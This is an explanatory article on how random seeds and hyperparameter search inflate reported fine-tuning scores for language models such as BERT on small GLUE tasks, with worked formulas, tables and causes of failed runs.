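# Random seeds in hyperparameter search: how tuning runs distort reported fine-tuning results, and how to report results that hold up

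## Fine-tuning, hyperparameter search and random seeds

Fine-tuning means taking a language model already trained on a large body of text and training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples so that it performs one task, such as judging whether a film review is favourable. Before fine-tuning, the researcher sets hyperparameters such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the model's weights), the batch size (how many examples go into one update) and the number of epochs (passes through the training data). Good values are hard to predict, so researchers usually run a hyperparameter search, training the model many times with different values and keeping those that score best. Each run also involves random choices, which are determined by a number called the random seed. A high score can therefore come from good hyperparameters or a lucky run, and researchers can't tell which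 from the score alone.

In the Hugging Face forum thread *Cant reproduce Optuna results*, a user describes a search of 50 training runs with Optuna, an open-source tool for hyperparameter search. The best run reached 83% accuracy, but the user could not reproduce that result by retraining with the same settings and seed. The user suspected the model's new final layer, which starts from random weights. That is a reasonable guess, since those weights differ each time unless the user sets the seed before creating the model, as a reply in another thread, *Fixing the random seed in the Trainer*, explains. Nobody worked out the actual cause, however. A second user had the same trouble after 100 runs and traced it to running the search on one GPU and retraining on a different one.

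The posted code sets the seed to 0, and Hugging Face's training routine, the Trainer, resets to its seed at the start of every run in a search (a forum reply in *Is the trainer's seed reset at every model_init?* confirms this). So the 50 runs probably shared one seed, and the failure to repeat 83% may have had more to do with the machine or the code than with a lucky seed. Either way, the user treated the result of one run as a property of the settings.

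### Searching, then reporting

A configuration is one choice of hyperparameters, such as a learning rate of 0.00002 with batches of 16 for three epochs. A trial is one training run during the search, with one configuration and one seed. The search is the whole set of trials from which the researcher chooses a configuration. A configuration's search score is its score in the trial or trials that used it, such as the forum user's 83%.

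Researchers pick the configurations to try in three common ways. Grid search tries every combination of a few chosen values for each hyperparameter. Lopez-Piqueres, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MetaTT*, did this for a new kind of adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. Their grid had seven values of the adapter's rank (its size), two of a scaling factor, two learning rates and three batch sizes, which makes 84 configurations for each task and each base model. Random search draws combinations at random from the allowed ranges. Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, call grid search wasteful and used 500 random trials for each search. A full pass through the 84-point grid, for example, tests only two learning rates, 42 times each, while random search would try a new learning rate in nearly every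 trial.

After each trial, Bayesian search fits a statistical model to the scores so far, uses it to predict the scores of untried configurations, and next tries one whose predicted score is high or very uncertain. This can save trials, but a lucky early score also pulls later trials towards the configuration that got it. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, cite a study by Melis and colleagues that ran as many as 1,500 rounds of Bayesian search on a single kind of model.

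In the standard routine, as Dodge and colleagues describe it, a researcher trains some number of models, scores each on validation data, and scores the best one on test data. Researchers who fine-tune models often add a step, retraining the chosen configuration under several seeds and reporting the score from those reruns. Lopez-Piqueres and colleagues, for example, ran their grid "without fixing random seeds" because they only wanted to find promising regions, and on the largest datasets they cut the search runs to a single epoch. They then ran the best configurations on three fixed seeds, or two for the large datasets, and reported the averages. Separating search from reporting in this way is common and sensible, but whether it keeps chance from distorting the reported results depends on details that papers often leave out.

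### What a seed controls

A computer's random numbers come from a formula. Start the formula from the same seed and it produces the same sequence, so anything that draws on the sequence happens the same way again. In fine-tuning, that covers:

- The starting weights of the new layer. A pretrained model has no output for "favourable" and "unfavourable", so the researcher adds a small classification layer. Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language model from Google, in a version with 340 million parameters. Only the 2,048 in the final layer began at random, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02.
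- The order of the training data. The program shuffles the examples before each epoch. Every update starts from the weights that the previous one left behind, so a different order leads to a different final model.
- Dropout, a guard against overfitting. At each training step the program sets a random share of some layers' outputs to zero.
- Sometimes, the data split. If the researcher divides one pool of examples into training, validation and test parts at random, a seed decides which example lands where. Raste and colleagues give this its own name, the data seed, and keep it separate from the model seed that governs training.

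One seed often controls all of these, but each can have its own. Dodge and colleagues used separate seeds for the starting weights and the data order to measure the effect of each.

Training noise is the spread of scores when only the seed changes. It seems to matter most when data is scarce. *PaPaformer* (2025), a paper on assembling small language models from separately trained parts, reports high sensitivity to the seed only on tasks with smaller fine-tuning sets.

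Random and Bayesian search both use a sampler that draws configurations with its own random numbers, so reproducing a search requires fixing the sampler's seed as well as the training seeds. Optuna's *FAQ* explains how to fix the sampler's seed so that the tool proposes the same configurations again, but it gives two warnings. If several trials run in parallel, the order in which they finish can change which configurations come next, making the search very difficult to repeat. If training itself is random, the same configuration can return a different score, which leads a Bayesian sampler to propose different configurations afterwards.

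Fixing the seeds may make training exactly repeatable on one machine. Raste and colleagues fixed both the model seed and the data seed, trained 50 times on CPUs and got no variation. Most fine-tuning runs on the software library PyTorch, whose documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026) warns that identical seeds may give different results on a different release, a different platform, or a GPU instead of a CPU. This is partly because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. PyTorch has several implementations of attention (the core operation of a language model), and each adds in its own order. Some GPU operations also run their parts in an order that varies from run to run. The differences are tiny at first, but thousands of updates can amplify them.

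Results can vary even when every library's seed is fixed. In the thread *Can not reproduce result when finetune BERT model*, a forum user had fixed the seed in every library and switched on the deterministic GPU settings, but the results still changed between sessions. After two days of debugging, the user found that the code passed the training examples through a Python set, which has no fixed order, so the model saw different input data each time.

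### GLUE and its small tasks

Much of the evidence on seeds in fine-tuning comes from GLUE, a collection of nine English language-understanding tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. They deliberately included tasks with little training data to favour models that bring general knowledge of language from elsewhere. The largest tasks have more than 360,000 training examples. The four that Dodge and colleagues studied are far smaller, and three of them have under 10,000.

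| Task | What the model must judge | Metric | Score for always giving the commonest answer | Training examples | Validation examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | Accuracy | 0.53 | 2.5k | 277 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences from the news mean the same | Average of accuracy and F1 | 0.75 | 3.7k | 409 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical English | Matthews correlation | 0.00 | 8.6k | 1,043 |
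| SST | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | Accuracy | 0.51 | 67k | 873 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers. The other two metrics exist because some of these datasets are lopsided. Write TP and TN for the positive and negative examples that the model gets right, FP for negatives it wrongly marks positive, and FN for positives it misses. Then

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

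and the Matthews correlation is

(TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for uninformed guessing, which is why CoLA's baseline is zero. MRPC's baseline is high because about 68% of its pairs are paraphrases. A model that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 0.68 and an F1 of about 0.81, which average to roughly 0.75. A score of 0.80 on MRPC is therefore a much weaker result than 0.80 on RTE.

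The right-hand column matters most for judging a search. RTE has 277 validation examples, so each answer changes accuracy by 0.36 of a percentage point, and a model that happens to get ten more right gains 3.6 points. On SST, the same ten answers add 1.1 points. Evaluation-set noise is the error from scoring a model on a finite set of examples. It is separate from training noise, because a single finished model with no randomness left would still score differently on another 277 sentence pairs.

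Validation examples matter so much because GLUE's organisers withhold the test labels. To get a test score, researchers must upload predictions to the benchmark's website. For four of the nine datasets, including CoLA, the labels have never been public. The site also allows each user only two submissions a day, a limit Wang and colleagues introduced to prevent overfitting to the private data. Scoring all 84 configurations of the *MetaTT* grid would therefore take six weeks. In practice, researchers search on the validation examples and often report results on them too. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) traces the habit back to BERT and its successor RoBERTa.

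A researcher uses the selection set to choose configurations and decide when to stop training, and uses the reporting set only for the final score. Anyone who chooses configurations and reports results on the same 277 RTE examples is using one set for both purposes.

### Contamination and the unseeded search

Contamination is luck from the search that ends up in the reported score. Suppose a configuration would average 80% on RTE over many seeds and many fresh sets of examples, but scored 83% in its one trial in the search. If it wins and the researcher publishes 83%, three points of that score are luck. Selection inflation is the average amount by which a winning configuration's search score exceeds its true average score.

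Suppose instead that the researcher retrains the winning configuration with five new seeds and publishes the average. This removes the luck of the original run, because the new runs had no part in the choice. But the configuration may have won partly because it suits the 277 sentence pairs used in the search, and if the new runs are scored on the same pairs, it will keep that advantage under any seed. Avoiding contamination altogether requires both a separate reporting set and reporting seeds, the seeds for the final runs, that differ from the search seeds.

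Assigning and recording a different seed for each trial does not reduce the selection inflation in a search's best score. Compare a search of 50 unseeded trials, each drawing its own randomness, with one in which the researcher assigns the seeds 1 to 50 and records them. In both searches, each trial's score is its configuration's true average plus an independent error. The errors come from the same distribution because a seed of 17 is no more likely to produce a high score than one taken from the system clock. The best of the 50 scores therefore has the same distribution in both searches, and so does the selection inflation.

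Because the search was unseeded, the winning run cannot be repeated. If the rerun score is three points lower, nobody can check whether the first score came from a lucky seed, a bug, or a change of GPU. Nor can anyone show that the final runs were separate from the search. They very probably were if each trial drew a fresh random seed, since three reporting seeds are unlikely to match any of 84 drawn from several billion. But leaving the seed unset does not always produce fresh randomness. Hugging Face's Trainer, for example, defaults to seed 42. Lopez-Piqueres and colleagues used the Trainer, and 42 is one of their three reporting seeds. Without a record of the search seeds, a reader cannot tell whether their trials drew new randomness each time or whether many ran on a seed that later went into the reported average.

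## Why the best score of a search is too high

A search score is the configuration's true average score plus an error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. If a researcher chooses one configuration in advance and trains it many times, the errors average out. But the highest of 30 scores is too high on average, because the configuration that comes top is more likely than the rest to have had a lucky run, as well as more likely to be a good one.

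*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a methods guide for researchers who train agents by trial and error, describes the extreme case, in which every configuration is equally good. With two of them, the researcher reports whichever was luckier. With 100 or 1,000, a large overestimate somewhere becomes nearly certain, and the reported score keeps rising although the method is no better. The guide states the general rule as an inequality:

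E[max Ḡₕ] ≥ max E[Ḡₕ]

Here Ḡₕ is the measured average score of configuration h, and E is the expected value. So on average, the best measured score is at least as high as the true score of the best configuration. This holds for any distribution of scores, but the size of the gap depends on the distribution.

### How much of the winner's lead is real

Write the search score of configuration i as

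scoreᵢ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢ

where μ is the average over all the configurations that the search might draw, aᵢ is how much better or worse than that the configuration truly is, and eᵢ is the error. Assume that the aᵢ follow a normal distribution with standard deviation t, the errors follow one with standard deviation s, and all of them are independent. So t measures how much configurations really differ, and s measures the noise.

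The sum of two independent normal variables is also normal, and their variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²). On average, the highest of T such scores exceeds the mean by m·√(t² + s²), where m is the expected maximum of T draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of m rises slowly, from 1.54 for 10 draws to 2.04 for 30, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

The remaining step is to divide this lead into merit and luck. Under the normal assumption, a configuration that scores x points above average is truly better than average by x·t²/(t² + s²), in expectation. The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. It applies to the winner as well, because the other configurations' scores carry no further information about how good the winner is. Multiplying gives:

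- observed lead = m·√(t² + s²)
- real lead = m·t² / √(t² + s²)
- selection inflation = m·s² / √(t² + s²)

In a search where configurations differ by t = 1 point and the noise is s = 2 points, the best of 30 configurations with one seed each beats the average configuration by 2.04 × 2.24, or about 4.6 points. Only 0.9 points of that lead are real, and most of the other 3.7 will disappear when somebody trains the configuration again.

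More trials raise the reported score much more than they improve the model. Going from 30 configurations to 100 raises the expected score of the best-scoring configuration by 1.04 points and its true quality by 0.21.

The same 30 training runs can also cover fewer configurations with several seeds each. Averaging over k seeds reduces the noise variance from s² to s²/k. Fewer configurations also mean a smaller m.

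| Configurations × seeds | m | Noise left in each average | Observed lead | Real lead | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 1 | 2.04 | 2.00 | 4.57 | 0.91 | 3.65 |
| 15 × 2 | 1.74 | 1.41 | 3.01 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 × 3 | 1.54 | 1.15 | 2.35 | 1.01 | 1.34 |
| 6 × 5 | 1.27 | 0.89 | 1.70 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 3 × 10 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.29 |

The real lead barely changes across the first four rows, while the inflation falls by almost four fifths. In this example, repeating seeds makes the search score much more accurate and barely lowers the quality of the final model. This depends on the noise being larger than the differences between configurations. With the values swapped (t = 2 and s = 1), 30 configurations with one seed each give a real lead of 3.65 points, against 2.96 for 10 configurations with three seeds each. A researcher who expects large differences between configurations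 should try more of them and accept some inflation, provided they leave the search score out of the results table.

### The configuration the search should have chosen

Noise also leads the search to the wrong configuration. The truly best of 30 configurations is m·t, or 2.04 points, better than average, but the winner is only 0.91 points better. Of the 3.65 points of inflation, 2.53 are the gap between the winning score and the best configuration's true average, and 1.13 are the gap between that average and the winner's own. Rerunning the winner corrects the score but can't recover the 1.13 points. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* criticizes the usual routine of searching and then rerunning for the same reason, since the reruns give an unbiased score for the chosen configuration but tend to underestimate what the method could do with the best one.

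*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) measured this shortfall by simulation. The researchers tested four learning algorithms on six small control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. For every task they tried 48 hyperparameter settings of each neural-network algorithm and 72 of each simpler one, and ran every combination 250 times. An average over 250 runs is close to a setting's true average score. They then imitated a researcher with a small budget by drawing three of the 250 runs for each setting, with replacement, and choosing the setting with the best three-run average. They subtracted the chosen setting's 250-run average from that of the truly best setting.

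Patterson and colleagues use the term "bias" for how much worse the chosen setting is than the best one, which corresponds to the 1.13 points above, not the 3.65. They found that for DQN, a well-known neural-network algorithm, the bias is large with few seeds and approaches zero as the number grows. With ten seeds or fewer, tuning separately for each task gave several times as much bias as picking one setting for all six tasks, which averages over more runs.

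They also state that the bias grows with the number of configurations, though their plot varies only the seeds. The bias also grows in the normal model. With t = 1, s = 2 and a single seed, the expected shortfall is 0.85 points for 10 configurations, 1.13 for 30 and 1.39 for 100, and the inflation is 2.8, 3.7 and 4.5 points.

Patterson and colleagues used the same 250 runs to simulate 10,000 papers, each of which tuned the four algorithms on a few runs per setting and then ranked them. With three runs per setting, the ranking was wrong in 47% of the simulated papers on one task, 54% on another and 7% on the pole-balancing task. With 30 runs, these figures fell to 22%, 14% and 0%. Reinforcement learning is noisier than most fine-tuning, so these percentages don't carry over to GLUE, but choosing settings from a handful of noisy runs causes the same kind of error in both.

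### Where the formula bends

Scores are often not normally distributed. On the pole-balancing task, about 70% of DQN runs with default settings scored around 20 and the other 30% around 250, so the true average is about 89. A setting has a 2.7% chance of getting three good runs out of three. If all 48 settings behaved like this, the chance that at least one got three good runs would be about 73%, in which case the researcher would report 250 for a setting that averages about 89. Skew in the other direction, where most runs score about the same and a few fail badly, has the opposite effect. The failures increase s without raising the best score, so the formula overstates the inflation.

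The value of t depends on which configurations are compared. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), another reinforcement-learning study, found that scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of the cases it compared, but that the two spreads were about the same among the top quarter of configurations. The winner nearly always comes from that top group, and when t equals s, half of its lead is inflation. A search over a wide range can therefore have a t well above s overall and still choose among its best configurations largely by chance.

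T may be larger than the number of trials in the log. Many training scripts score the model after every epoch and keep the best checkpoint, which is a second search inside each run. *GeNeX* (2026), a paper on overfitting to validation data, argues that the risk rises with the number of runs multiplied by the number of checkpoints. Thirty runs with three checkpoints each give 90 chances at a high score. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so the effective number of chances is between 30 and 90, and the observed lead in the running example is between 4.6 and 5.5 points.

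Trials that nobody logged are also part of the search. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* that users often try different ways of preparing the data by hand without realising that this is tuning. Someone who tries three ways of cleaning the text, keeps the best and then starts a 30-trial search has looked at more than 30 results. An evaluation that ignores the earlier attempts will probably make the model look better than it is.

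The formula treats trials as independent draws, so it suits random search better than Bayesian search. Researchers can also simulate or estimate the average best score of n random trials. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) studies this quantity, which some papers report as a curve.

### Luck with seeds and luck with examples

So far s has stood for all the noise in a score. This noise comes from both training and the evaluation set, and the two sources need different remedies.

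Evaluation-set noise affects which configuration a search picks only when some examples suit one configuration better than another. If the 277 validation examples of RTE happen to be easy for every configuration, all the scores rise and the ranking stays the same. But suppose two models are equally accurate in general, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of examples. On 277 examples, the difference in their accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.10/277), or about 1.9 points. One model can easily lead by two points without being any better, and a rerun on the same examples may repeat the lead.

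In the running example, suppose the 2 points of noise consist of 1.73 points of training noise and 1 point of evaluation-set noise, since the variances, 3 and 1, add up to 4. The inflation splits in proportion to these variances. With 30 configurations and one seed each, the winner's 4.57-point lead then consists of 0.91 points of real advantage, 2.74 of luck with the seed and 0.91 of luck with the examples. If the researcher retrains the winner on many new seeds and scores it on the same selection set, the expected lead drops to 1.83 points, half of which is still luck with the examples. Scoring those reruns on fresh examples lowers it to 0.91.

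Running more seeds during the search doesn't fully correct the best score. With 10 configurations and three seeds each, luck with the seed falls from 2.74 points to 0.89, but luck with the examples only falls from 0.91 to 0.89. All the seeds of a configuration are scored on the same examples, so averaging over seeds doesn't remove the effect of the examples.

*Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017), a paper on tuning algorithms automatically, notes that the supply of test problems is often limited, whereas there are infinitely many seeds. The same is true of fine-tuning. Trying a new seed takes one more training run, while people have to write and label new examples for RTE. A researcher with a small dataset can therefore run more seeds to reduce the effect of luck with seeds as far as the available computing power allows, but has to plan for luck with examples by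 setting some aside before the search begins.

### Overfitting the selection set

Researchers described luck with the selection set long before they fine-tuned language models. The best-known account is Cawley and Talbot's *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010). They mainly used kernel ridge regression, an older type of classifier that compares examples through a similarity function. Training it means solving a system of linear equations, with no random starting weights or shuffling, so training noise did not cause the distortions they found.

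In one experiment they generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each. On each, they adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to reduce the cross-validation error, which is measured by training on part of the data, scoring on the rest, and repeating with different parts held out. Because they had generated the data, they could also calculate the true error. Averaged over the datasets, the cross-validation error fell at every step, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, as the tuning started to fit chance features of the sample.

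Cawley and Talbot traced the problem to the variance of the selection score. Even a score that is right on average can be a poor guide, because the researcher has only one sample of data and picks whatever scores best on it. When they chose hyperparameters on 100 validation sets of 64 examples each, the choices varied widely and some of the resulting models were poor. With 256 examples per set, the choices clustered around the true optimum.

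On real data, they compared a simple version of the classifier, with one similarity setting for all input features, to a flexible version with a separate setting for each feature. The flexible version can do everything the simple one can, but on most of the thirteen benchmarks it did better on the selection criterion and worse on the test data, because its extra hyperparameters gave the tuning more ways to fit the sample. For example, on a heart-disease dataset the criterion improved from 42.6 to 37.0 (lower is better), while the test error rose from 16.7% to 22.8%.

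Cawley and Talbot's last experiment is the closest to what people do on GLUE. They chose the hyperparameters once, using all the data, and then ran ten-fold cross-validation with those values fixed. For comparison, they repeated the choice inside every fold, so that the test examples never influenced it. Choosing once on all the data gave a lower estimated error on all thirteen benchmarks, even though there were only two hyperparameters to tune. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points and was statistically significant on eleven benchmarks. Cawley and Talbot note that it was often about as large as the differences between competing algorithms.

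Much larger and more recent searches behave similarly. Fregonara and colleagues compared tuning on the test set with tuning on a separate validation set, and found that the first overfitted significantly on every benchmark they tried. They conclude that it is unfair to compare models tuned in these two different ways.

### Overtuning

If every candidate's score is inflated equally, the inflation doesn't change which configuration the search picks. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, therefore separate two effects that earlier work had often mixed. They call the gap between the winner's true error and its validation error meta-overfitting, which is selection inflation measured as error instead of score. They use overtuning only for a search that replaces a better configuration with a worse one.

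Let cₙ be the configuration with the best validation score after n trials, and let err(c) be its true error, where lower is better. Then

overtuning after n trials = err(cₙ) − min{err(c₁), …, err(cₙ)}

The minimum covers only configurations that were in the lead at some point, not everything the search tried. Suppose the first configuration has a true error of 20%, a later leader has 16%, and the final winner has 18%. Overtuning is then 2 points. Schneider and colleagues also divide it by the largest improvement any leader made over the first configuration, here 4 points. This gives a relative overtuning of 0.5, which means the search lost half of its gain. At 1 it lost all of its gain, and above 1 the winner is worse than the first configuration.

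The best validation score can be too optimistic even without overtuning. In one of their examples, a first configuration has a validation error of 30% and a true error of 40%, and a second has 20% and 35%. The second configuration's validation error is 15 points too low, but choosing it was correct because its true error is lower, so overtuning is zero. The gap doesn't matter to someone who only wants a good model, but it makes the 20% misleading as a published result.

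To find out how common overtuning is, Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the records of searches from seven published collections. They found none in about 60% of searches. In another 10% or so, the search lost less than a tenth of its gain. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the first or default configuration. These shares leave out the 38.5% of searches in which tuning improved the test score by less than 0.001, because dividing by such a small gain makes the relative measure unstable. This excludes every search whose first configuration had the best test score of all its leaders, so the 10% doesn't count any of those searches that then moved to something worse.

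There is also an error in the other direction, because Schneider and colleagues had to estimate the true errors from finite test sets. The lowest of several noisy estimates is too low on average, for the same reason that the best search score is too high, so some of the overtuning they measured is probably noise in the test data.

For comparison, in the running example with 30 single-seed configurations, nearly one search in four would pick a configuration that is truly worse than the first one tried. The noise in that example is twice as large as the real differences between configurations, and the searches in the reanalysis were probably less noisy overall.

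Most of the data comes from models trained from scratch on tables, such as customer or patient records. Six of the seven collections cover decision trees, small neural networks and similar methods on this kind of data. The seventh, PD1, covers larger networks trained on images and text, and showed very little overtuning. Schneider and colleagues describe none of the seven as fine-tuning. Results also varied between collections: one had almost no overtuning, while two had some in more than half of the searches and the severe kind in more than 15%. The overall 10% is an average over this mix of data, so it is not a reliable estimate of the risk for a BERT model on RTE.

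*Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) found even less cause for concern when it compared methods for choosing a learning algorithm together with its hyperparameters, over searches of up to 200 trials. Validation results were consistently a little better than test results, as selection inflation would predict, but the two improved together, and stopping the search early would not have helped. The comparison still used separate test data.

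Dataset size explains part of the disagreement. One of the seven collections covers 500 random configurations run on ten classification problems, with 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples for training and validation together. Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these searches and found that moving from 500 examples to 5,000 roughly halved the odds of any overtuning. Replacing a single validation split with five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation cut the odds by almost 40%.

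The inflation also shrank with more data. For a small neural network tuned for accuracy with a single validation split, their fitted model implies that the winner's validation accuracy was about 4.8 points too high with 500 examples, 100 of them used for validation, and 2.2 points too high with 5,000 examples, 1,000 of them used for validation. The validation sets of RTE, with 277 examples, and MRPC, with just over 400, fall between those two sizes.

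## Measuring how much the seed changes results on small GLUE tasks

The worked examples so far used an assumed 2 points of noise in each search score. A researcher can measure the actual noise by training one configuration many times with different seeds and checking how far the scores spread. Using separate seeds for the starting weights and the data order, and running every initialisation with every data order, shows how much each contributes to the spread and whether a good score depends on a lucky combination of the two.

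The usual summary of variation across seeds is the standard deviation of the scores. It should be reported with the share of failed runs, those that do no better than always predicting the most common label, because on small tasks a few failures can affect the standard deviation more than everything else does. Estimating the standard deviation also takes many runs. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true value is 0.5 to 6 times the estimate with three runs, 0.6 to 2.9 times with five, and 0.8 to 1.4 times with 25.

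### 2,100 runs of BERT with only the seeds changed

Most later work starts from an experiment by Dodge and colleagues. In every run, they fine-tuned the large version of BERT for three epochs with a learning rate of 0.00002, a batch size of 16 and a dropout rate of 0.1. On MRPC, RTE and CoLA they paired each of 25 initialisation seeds with each of 25 data-order seeds, for 625 runs per task. On SST, which is larger, they used 15 of each, for 225 runs. The table gives scores and standard deviations in points, or hundredths of the metric. The published scores come from two other groups that used the same model and training procedure.

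| Task | Standard deviation, all runs | Same initialisation | Same data order | Best run | Published scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 91.4 | 90.7 and 88.0 |
| RTE | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 77.3 | 70.0 and 70.4 |
| CoLA | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 and 60.6 |
| SST | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 95.1 | 92.5 and 93.2 |

The best RTE run got 214 of the 277 validation pairs right, while the published scores correspond to 194 and 195. On MRPC, the best run also beat the published scores of three newer models, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT, so a results table listing BERT at 91.4 would rank it first because of its seeds. Dodge and colleagues chose the best of 625 runs by its validation score and openly reported that same score to show how misleading such comparisons can be.

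They also found that scoring the models ten times per epoch raised the expected best score compared with scoring only at the end, so they recommend frequent scoring. This is sensible for someone who wants a good model, but it also increases selection inflation.

Fixing only one of the two seeds barely reduces the spread in results. On RTE, fixing the initialisation seed removes about 9% of the variance, and fixing the data-order seed removes about 6%. The remaining 85% or so comes from the interaction between the two seeds, plus any randomness that neither controls.

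Dodge and colleagues also argue that some seeds are better than others. On each task they compared the best and worst initialisation seeds, then the best and worst data-order seeds, and found a statistically significant difference in all eight comparisons. But they picked the best and worst seeds by their scores. If all 25 seeds were equally good, comparing the best with the worst would still typically give a p-value of about 0.005, and five of their eight p-values are around that size or larger. The strongest result, for initialisation on MRPC, has a p-value of 0.000002 and is much harder to attribute to chance.

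The rankings provide better evidence. Initialisation seed 12 came first on RTE and CoLA, second on MRPC and third on SST. All four tasks use a classification layer of the same size, so the seed produced the same starting weights each time. If the rankings were random, the chance of at least one seed finishing in the top three on all four tasks would be about one in 200. Some starting weights may therefore be better for BERT, but this is no reason to expect seed 12 to help with a different model.

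### When some runs fail

Many runs on the three smaller tasks learned nothing useful and scored close to what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. On MRPC and RTE, the scores therefore form two peaks, one for the runs that worked and one for the runs that failed, which a standard deviation describes poorly.

Suppose that 80% of runs on RTE succeed, with scores that average 70 and have a standard deviation of 2.5, and that the other 20% score 53. Over all runs, the average is 66.6, lower than about nine in ten of the successful runs, and the standard deviation is 7.2. The best of 625 runs would score about 78, compared with about 89 if all the scores were normally distributed with that average and standard deviation. The best score is lower because it comes from the successful runs, whose scores are much closer together. The assumed scores and success rate are invented,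 but the resulting standard deviation and best score are close to the 6.9 and 77.3 that Dodge and colleagues measured.

The relevant noise for the selection inflation formula in this example is therefore closer to 2.5 points than 7.2. Failed runs cause a different problem, which is that the search can miss the best configuration. If 20% of runs fail and the search tries each configuration once, it will discard the best one one time in five because its only run failed.

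Dodge and colleagues noticed that failures often show up within the first epoch, so they designed a rule that starts many runs and finishes only the promising ones. On MRPC, with enough computation for 20 full runs, the best version of the rule started 41 runs and stopped all but 11 after 30% of training. The rule saves computation, but it is a search over seeds, so the best run's score is as inflated as any other search score.

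### Why the runs failed

In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested and rejected two earlier explanations for the failures. One was the small size of the datasets, and the other was catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned in pretraining while it learns a new task.

To test whether forgetting explained the failures, Mosbach and colleagues took three failed and three successful RTE models and measured how well each could still predict missing words, the task BERT was pretrained on. The failed models had become worse at it, mostly because of changes in the top layers. Restoring the pretrained weights in about 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover the ability. The failed models had also never learned RTE. Their training loss stayed near 0.69, the value for guessing between two answers, so learning the new task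 can't have caused the forgetting. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the forgetting was a result of the failed training.

To test the effect of dataset size, they cut CoLA, MRPC and QNLI (a larger GLUE task about whether a sentence answers a question) down to 1,000 training examples and trained with 25 seeds on each. Many more runs failed with the usual three epochs, which is only about 190 updates on 1,000 examples. When they trained on the same examples for as many updates as the full dataset would have given, no run failed on MRPC or QNLI and one failed on CoLA. Average scores were still lower, as one would expect with less data, but the spread was almost back to normal. Small datasets cause failures mainly because three epochs on them give too few updates.

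The failed runs had vanishing gradients. Training uses gradients to update the model's weights, and in a failed run only the top layers had gradients large enough to be useful. In a successful run, the lower layers' gradients were also small for the first 70 updates, but then grew, and by the end were nearly a hundred times larger than in the failed run.

Part of the blame lies with a missing line in BERT's optimiser, the routine that turns gradients into weight changes. The standard optimiser, Adam, keeps a running average m of the gradients and a running average v of their squares. At step t, with gradient g, it computes

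m ← 0.9·m + 0.1·g

v ← 0.999·v + 0.001·g²

and then changes the weight by the learning rate times m/√v (plus a tiny constant in the denominator). Both averages start at zero, so at first they are too small. Adam corrects for this by dividing m by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and v by 1 − 0.999ᵗ. The version of Adam released with BERT leaves out this bias correction. Its steps are therefore too large by a factor of

(1 − 0.9ᵗ) / √(1 − 0.999ᵗ)

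which is 3.2 at the first step, about 6.5 at step 10 and still 3.2 at step 100. Three epochs on RTE in batches of 16 take 468 steps, and at the last of them the factor is 1.6, so the model spends the whole run taking steps that are too large. On SST, which takes about 12,600 steps, the factor drops below 1.1 in the first 14% of training. BERT's recipe does raise the learning rate gradually at the start, but on RTE this warm-up lasts only about 47 steps.

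In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of the missing correction with 50 seeds on each of four small tasks. Without the correction, 48% of the RTE runs scored below 55%, which is close to guessing. With it, the spread was much smaller on all four tasks. In a separate set of 20 corrected runs, the average score was 69.5 on RTE (standard deviation 2.5), 90.8 on MRPC (1.3) and 63.0 on CoLA (1.5). Many popular libraries had adopted the uncorrected optimiser, though Hugging Face's library made the corrected version its default in July 2019. Zhang and colleagues list the experiment by Dodge and colleagues among those that used the uncorrected version.

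Mosbach and colleagues recommend adding the correction, training for 20 epochs instead of three, and changing nothing else. They compared this recipe with the default one and with Mixout, an earlier technique that keeps the fine-tuned weights close to the pretrained ones. Each row of the table summarises 25 seeds. The MRPC scores are F1 alone, so they can't be compared with those of Dodge and colleagues.

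| Task | Recipe | Standard deviation | Average | Best of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Default | 4.5 | 50.9 | 67.5 |
| RTE | Mixout | 7.9 | 65.3 | 74.4 |
| RTE | Correction and 20 epochs | 2.7 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| MRPC | Default | 3.9 | 84.0 | 91.2 |
| MRPC | Mixout | 3.8 | 87.8 | 91.8 |
| MRPC | Correction and 20 epochs | 0.8 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
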